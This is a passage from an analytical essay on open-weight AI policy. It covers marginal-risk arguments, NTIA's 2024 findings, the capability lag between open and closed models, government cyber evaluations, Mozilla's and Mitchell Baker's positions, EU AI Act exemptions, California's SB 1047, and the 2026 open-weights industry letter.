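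This argument works well for abilities that open models already have, because banning a criminal from a closed service achieves little if he can download something just as good. But for abilities that only closed models have, it works badly, since he then has to become a customer, steal the weights or go without. The point about laptops doesn't help much either, because Krikorian's own example of a frontier-class open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is far too big to run on one.

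Another reply is that people should build better open safety tools, since safety, as the first Columbia Convening argued, depends on more than the model. More than 45 experts met at a second convening, in San Francisco in November 2024, to plan such work. The list of participants includes Surman but not Baker. Their research agenda, summarised in Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* (2024), starts from the premise that no model is safe for every use. Developers often can't find a filter that suits their product and languages, and they have no standard way to compare existing filters. The participants proposed shared tests, open filters and a "cookbook" for using them. They also noted that filters made for text don't suit agents, whose actions may each look harmless but do damage in combination.

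This work is useful and addresses a neglected problem. The tools would help a hospital or a small company that wants to use an open model responsibly. But they protect people only if whoever runs the model installs them, which an attacker won't do.

The best reply is to measure marginal risk, the harm a released model makes possible beyond what closed models and existing tools already allow. Suppose an open model gives someone instructions for a bomb. If a library or search engine would have supplied the same instructions as quickly, the release added almost no risk, however alarming the transcript looks. This is the right comparison for regulators, and it turns the claim that "closed models can be abused too" into a question that evidence can answer. Its weakness is that each release becomes one of the existing tools against which people judge the next one, so many small increases in risk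 could add up to a large one without any single release looking dangerous.

### What the US government concluded in 2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, used this test when the White House asked it whether to restrict open weights. It received 332 public comments. According to Baker's paper, the agency concluded that the evidence of added risk "did not warrant restricting open weight models".

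That accurately describes the agency's advice at the time, but it omits half of the finding. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) concludes that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. The NTIA (2024) fact sheet advises against restrictions only "for currently available systems", meaning those available more than two years ago.

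NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and restrict access if a model crossed them. It recommended tracking how long open models take to match the abilities of the leading closed ones. It also warned that proof of a serious risk might arrive only after someone had developed or released the model that posed it. That is a problem for a wait-and-see approach, because nobody can recall a model once it is openly released. Baker can fairly cite NTIA's report against the restrictions proposed in 2023 and 2024, but it provides very little evidence about the models of late 2026.

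### How far behind open models are

The lag that NTIA wanted to track has shrunk considerably since then. The estimates in the table are based on different tests, so only their general direction is informative.

| Period | What was compared | Open models' lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | General benchmarks | About 18 months | A comment that NTIA cites |
| Models released January to September 2025 | Hacking skill | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
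| December 2025 | General capability, on external data | 4 to 8 months | AISI |
| July 2026 | Hacking skill | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Length of task a model can finish | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |

Mozilla calculated its figure from data collected by METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI can complete. Epoch AI, another research group, also puts the average lag at about four months. Neither figure comes from Mozilla's survey of developers or measures hacking.

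Open models may trail closed ones by more than four months in hacking. AISI cautioned that its July estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and another closed model made in April. The UK and US institutes later tested Kimi K3 together. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat every earlier open model at offensive hacking but remained far behind the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

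Closed models then advanced again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated company network with stronger defences than the one Mythos beat and no deliberately planted way in. The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

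AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. So the result doesn't show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without safeguards, so testing with them off is close to how an attacker would use an open model of the same ability.

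### What each side should predict

If the four-month lag held for hacking, an open model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear around March 2027, or around June with a seven-month lag. Either way, defenders have limited time to prepare, and the two sides disagree about what happens afterwards.

In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian predicts that defenders will gain the advantage over attackers, and argues that openness has consistently favoured defenders because they are more numerous and better coordinated. In a single release, Firefox's developers fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found. This shows how well a powerful model can improve open code, but Mythos is itself closed, and Mozilla needed Anthropic's permission to use it but did not need its weights. Baker writes that whether such tools help defenders depends on who controls them, who gets access and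 at what price, and she calls these "market structure and access questions rather than questions of open versus closed".

Open weights would still matter to defenders who are not invited, partly because of cost. AISI estimated that a long hacking test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far. Access to a closed model can also end suddenly, as it did in June 2026 when a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models for everyone. The order lasted only weeks, but more than 80 security leaders objected that it took tools away from defenders. Low prices and guaranteed access also help attackers.

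The figures on repairs support Krikorian's view less well. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and 97 of them, about 6 per cent, had patches. Some of the reports were recent, and most were not working exploits. Even so, as Krikorian acknowledges, people who can sort and fix bugs are scarcer than bugs, and making bugs easier to find doesn't increase the number of people who can fix them.

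If Baker and Krikorian are right, the share of known flaws that get fixed should clearly rise after an open model at this level is released, especially in small projects and public bodies that never had access to closed models. Successful break-ins should not rise much, and investigators should trace few of them to open models with their safeguards removed. If Amodei is right, break-ins should increase within months of the release, mostly by people who couldn't have used a closed model without its owner noticing, and mostly against organisations that are slow to patch. His argument also depends on defenders making good use of the months before the release. If the repair rate stays near 6 per cent, keeping the weights closed will have delayed the attacks without preventing many of them.

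## Concentration of power and the rules Baker and Mozilla want

Even if closed models turned out to be safer, Baker would still object to them, because she also minds who owns them. She made this case mainly in her late-2024 essay and her FOSDEM keynote. It has four steps:

1. A few big companies control AI, as a few controlled software in the 1990s, and Baker thinks newcomers can hardly break in without a great deal of money for computing power.
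2. AI will become part of how people think. Baker described a Silicon Valley figure's vision of an assistant that hears what its owner hears and remembers what the owner forgets, an "external brain". She found this likely and exciting, but "Microsoft can't own that or Google or Sam Altman".
3. AI is expensive partly because rich people designed it. Baker called it "no accident" that ChatGPT's architecture takes vast wealth, since billionaires founded OpenAI. Other designs are possible.
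4. People therefore need open alternatives that they can own, inspect and reproduce.

The point about thinking is her best reason for treating AI differently from older software. People can change browsers in an afternoon, but someone who leaves an assistant after years of conversations may lose all of them. Those conversations are stored in the harness, the software that gives the model memory and tools, and not in the model's weights. A company could therefore use an open-weight model and still build an assistant that is very hard to leave. Baker recognised this danger in 2026 and compared it with the way Microsoft absorbed whole product categories into Windows. She wants EU projects to help write the standards that let models and harnesses from different makers work together.

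Her explanation of the cost is less convincing. OpenAI's founders could afford large models, but companies kept building them mainly because larger models worked better. Hobbyists shrank Llama until it could run on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny computer, which made it cheap to run a model that Meta had already paid to train. DeepSeek cut the cost of training too, but it used a more efficient version of the same basic design and still needed a large cluster of specialised chips.

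Baker also told the FOSDEM audience that open source was never as cheap as people remember. AOL probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars on Mozilla's browser before its launch, and she needed 18 months to get AOL to buy the machines for building and testing it. She meant this as encouragement, but it also means that Firefox began with a large company's money.

The events of June 2026 are much better evidence for her. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. It had also asked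 OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). For Baker, this proves that people outside Europe can withdraw Europe's access to the best AI. A European hospital running an open-weight model on its own machines would have kept its access.

But in this case a government used its power, and an AI company suffered. A government can also stop a domestic developer from publishing its next set of weights. Open weights protect people who already have the model, but that protection becomes less useful as the model ages.

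### What open models leave with the big companies

Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, accept that the most open models let outsiders audit, adapt and build on AI, but argue that openness doesn't spread the resources behind it. Even non-profit developers usually rent computing power from large technology companies. They also need carefully built datasets, and running a model for millions of people is expensive. Developers make many of the important editorial decisions during training, so people who adapt a finished model inherit them. A company that gives a model away gets free work from volunteers and can set the standards that others build on. Widder and colleagues cite Mozilla's announcement of Mozilla.ai as an example of people treating openness as a remedy for concentrated power.

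Their critique still holds up fairly well, but they underestimated the competition. DeepSeek and Moonshot now build strong models from outside American Big Tech. Business Standard (2026) reports Mozilla's finding that the price of performance comparable to GPT-4 has fallen in three years from about $20 to about $0.40 per million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Mozilla credits much of the fall to open models, and customers of closed models benefit from it too. The companies that own the chips and data centres have lost much less, because open models also need that hardware.

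By 2026 Baker had conceded most of this, using Firefox as her example. Google released Chrome in 2008, advertised it on its own busy pages, tuned its other products for it and made it the default browser on Android phones. Firefox could compete with Chrome as a product, she writes, but competing with the whole of Google was harder. Her account leaves out any mistakes Mozilla made while she was running it. She also mentions that Microsoft now builds its browser on Chromium, Google's open-source browser code. This helps her critics' case more than her own, because a rival's use of the code has probably made Google stronger.

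Baker now says that open source alone supplies neither distribution nor the kind of money public markets provide. She calls how to finance frontier training for public benefit "a genuinely open question" and doesn't try to answer it. Her remedies rely on the state. The EU's Digital Markets Act would restrain the largest platforms, governments would buy open products, and public supercomputers would reserve a fixed share of their capacity for open projects. This is a better argument than the one she made at FOSDEM, but it relies less on openness.

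Since Baker left, Mozilla has tried to provide some distribution for AI models itself. Mistral announced in September 2026 that its models would help power Smart Window, Firefox's AI browsing assistant, in France and North America. This is a sensible use of Firefox, even though its market share is small.

### Ownership, and the money from Google

Baker also sees ownership as a way to protect a mission, and compares Mozilla with OpenAI. Both have operating companies as subsidiaries, she writes, but OpenAI's has investors who can earn a private return. Mozilla wholly owns its subsidiaries and has historically turned down investment, so it has no shareholders to satisfy when profit and mission conflict.

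The comparison is fair, but an organisation can depend on people who don't own it. Google, whose search payments keep Mozilla going, makes both the browser that overtook Firefox and some of the leading closed AI models. In her 2026 paper, Baker mentions only in passing that Mozilla uses Google's search, on a non-exclusive basis. Mozilla has campaigned against Google's YouTube, so the payments clearly haven't stopped it from criticising Google. Still, an organisation that would struggle without a dominant company's payments is an odd model of independence. Turning down investors also limits how much Mozilla can spend on AI, which may be why Mozilla.ai planned to seek them.

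### A third of the use, 4 per cent of the money

Mozilla announced in summer 2026 that open models "power roughly a third of real-world AI usage" but earn only 4 per cent of the revenue. "Real-world" is too broad, because the third refers to tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch easily between models. According to MIT Sloan, OpenRouter handles about 1 per cent of global spending on running AI models, and its users are unusually willing to try open ones.

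Mozilla's headline also probably combines a newer usage figure with an older revenue figure. The researchers Nagle and Yue found that closed models had almost 80 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens and nearly 96 per cent of its revenue between May and September 2025. That leaves open models with about 20 per cent of the usage and 4 per cent of the revenue. The Open Source Initiative gives the same 20 per cent figure when it cites Mozilla's data.

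Separate figures from Vercel, a platform for building web applications, confirm the price gap. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that in June 2026 open-weight models processed 29 per cent of Vercel's tokens for less than 4 per cent of the spending. Customers therefore paid at most about a tenth as much per token as they did for other models.

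Krikorian calls this gap "the prize" that companies are fighting over. Low revenue means that users keep the savings, so it isn't a failure in itself. People who run a model on their own hardware may pay its developer nothing, and they don't appear in these figures. But somebody has to pay to train the next model. Meta's advertising business paid for Llama, and a patron like that can withdraw its funding. Prices can also go back up. Mozilla recorded the first rise in an open model's list price in August 2026, when DeepSeek raised its output charges by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6.

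### Relying on Chinese models

Seven of the ten models OpenRouter's customers used most that month were open models from China. A European government that adopts one may simply depend on a Chinese company instead of an American one.

Baker warns that running one of these models on European servers doesn't give the user knowledge of how the developer trained it, or the ability to steer or replace it. How much this matters depends on the use. A national security service might need to understand every aspect of a model, while the maker of an ordinary consumer product might not. Baker doesn't tell Europe to avoid these models, but she wants adopters to have an exit plan if a model has no collaborative development process behind it.

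Baker doesn't say what the plan should contain. Krikorian offers some of the details, advising developers to keep a second model ready and to store the assistant's memory in a format that other systems can read. Adopters also need another model to switch to. Baker cites a Reuters report that China may limit foreign access to its top models. Downloaded copies would keep working, but their users would need a good successor from elsewhere, and someone would have to pay to train it. In *Mozilla President*, Surman (2026) hopes that Canada, the EU and other "middle powers" will build open AI together, but he doesn't give a budget.

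### Rules that protect incumbents

The joint statement that Baker signed in October 2023 warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power. If every developer needs a licence and a team of lawyers, a giant company can easily afford them, but a laboratory with five staff may give up.

About a week later, Mozilla's Surman (2023) called for binding AI rules in *AI Insight Forum*, a written submission to the US Senate, and said they should cover small companies and open-source developers too. He opposed a restrictive licensing regime because it would turn a few dominant companies into gatekeepers. He wanted a federal privacy law, and liability for whoever could have prevented the harm. Suppose a mental health service adapts a large laboratory's model and the resulting chatbot gives dangerous advice. The laboratory is usually better placed to fix faults from the original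 training, and the service to fix faults from how it used the model.

Surman also wanted the law to treat a small non-profit research group differently from a large company that releases open models as a business strategy. He warned that some companies use openness as a facade, and linked to Widder and colleagues' paper.

### The EU's exemptions

The EU's AI Act contains two limited open-source exemptions. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems, meaning finished applications, released under a free and open-source licence unless they are high-risk, do something the Act prohibits, or fall under its transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine.

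Article 53(2) covers general-purpose models. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The table shows what a developer then has to do.

| Duty | Ordinary open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes |
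| Give information to companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission and keep the model safe and secure | No | Yes |

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 computing operations. Excluding such models from the exemption makes sense because the exemption rests on publication replacing much of the paperwork. When a developer publishes an ordinary model's weights and design, other companies get much of the information the paperwork would have contained. Publication doesn't stop a very capable model from harming the public, and Recital 112 adds that compliance may be harder to arrange after an open release.

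The Act doesn't define "open source", as the law firm Orrick noted in *The EU AI Act* (2024). The European Commission later issued non-binding guidelines. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* reports that a developer who makes money from the model loses the exemption. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a developer also loses it if the model's licence allows only research or non-commercial use, or requires a further licence above a certain number of users. Llama's licence has had such a threshold, at 700 million monthly users.

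Mozilla lobbied for much of this. In *The EU's AI Act at One Year* (2025), it says it had long wanted rules for general-purpose models. In *Openness and AI*, Mozilla asked legislators to reserve special treatment for licences that match the Open Source Initiative's definition, and to specify which components a developer must release. The law now specifies these components but doesn't include training data, so DeepSeek-R1 could meet the licence and publication conditions even though its training data is secret.

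The Commission's guidelines already supply part of the published criteria Baker wants for models, so the bigger gap is probably in Article 2(12). Her summary of Article 53(2) omits the exclusion for systemic risk. The omission matters for her argument about European independence, because an open model good enough to replace Anthropic's best would almost certainly fall under that exclusion.

### California's SB 1047

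Mozilla was much less supportive of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have made developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train take precautions against catastrophes such as mass-casualty attacks. Mozilla (2024) published a letter it had sent that August with Hugging Face and EleutherAI, while Baker was executive chair. The three groups liked the bill's plan for public computing power but complained that it required "reasonable assurance" against disaster without specifying which tests would provide it. They argued that nobody expects the maker of a word processor to guarantee that no criminal will write a ransom note with it. They also feared that start-ups and universities would soon cross the bill's computing threshold, which a new state agency could change from 2027.

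Wiener told critics that the $100 million threshold protected small developers and that developers wouldn't have to be able to shut down copies of a model outside their control. Later in August he dropped the new agency and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a familiar legal standard. These changes addressed much of the letter, but Mozilla still had concerns when the bill passed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, partly because he thought a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could miss smaller dangerous ones, which is nearly the opposite of Mozilla's complaint.

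A real conflict remained, because a developer who publishes weights can promise very little about what strangers will do with them. The word-processor comparison doesn't resolve it, since a word processor barely adds to a criminal's abilities, whereas a sufficiently capable model might add a lot. If it does, a law that discourages its release has the effect legislators intended. California's later law, SB 53 of 2025, mostly avoids the problem. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, which is close to the transparency Surman had recommended to the Senate.

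Mozilla's request in California for a broader definition of open source is hard to reconcile with its position in Brussels, where it wanted a narrow one. The broader definition would include models released with "some legal or technical limitations", which describes Llama quite well. Mozilla may have worried less about a broad definition where the label brought no large exemption, but it doesn't make that argument in its letter.

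### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026 Mozilla joined an industry campaign against US restrictions on open weights. Kimi K3's release had alarmed Silicon Valley, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Mozilla was one of the 25 original signatories of the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia published. Microsoft's copy (2026) listed more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon. The decision to sign wasn't Baker's, because she had left Mozilla's boards more than a year earlier.

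The signatories admit that developers can't control weights after release. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and ask the government to give start-ups computing power, provide shared datasets and avoid "premature restrictions". Many signatories would profit. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computing power, so they get paid whichever model a customer picks. Widder and colleagues described this pattern in 2023.

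Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that refused to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), and it has a closed-model business to protect. In Anthropic's reply, Amodei denied ever wanting a ban and agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He doubted that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, because someone might quickly make a dangerous virus while a defence takes years. He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

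That is closer to Mozilla's 2023 position than the July letter is. Surman had told the Senate that requiring every project, "open source or not", to meet minimum criteria for responsible release is different from banning open source. The letter supports evaluation and "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" but doesn't propose a mandatory test. Mozilla and Amodei would probably still disagree about what should happen when an open model fails such a test.

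Mozilla also benefits from these positions, since it builds products on open models and invests in companies that use them. Its lobbying in Brussels is the best evidence that it isn't just protecting its allies, because the licence rule it wanted would have denied the exemption to Meta, which also signed the letter. The letter is weakest on the problem that worries Baker most, because the signatories praise competition at length but don't ask for enforcement, which several of them would be among the first to face. By contrast, Surman told the Senate that open source works especially well alongside strong competition rules, and Baker relies on the Digital Markets Act to restrain the biggest platforms.
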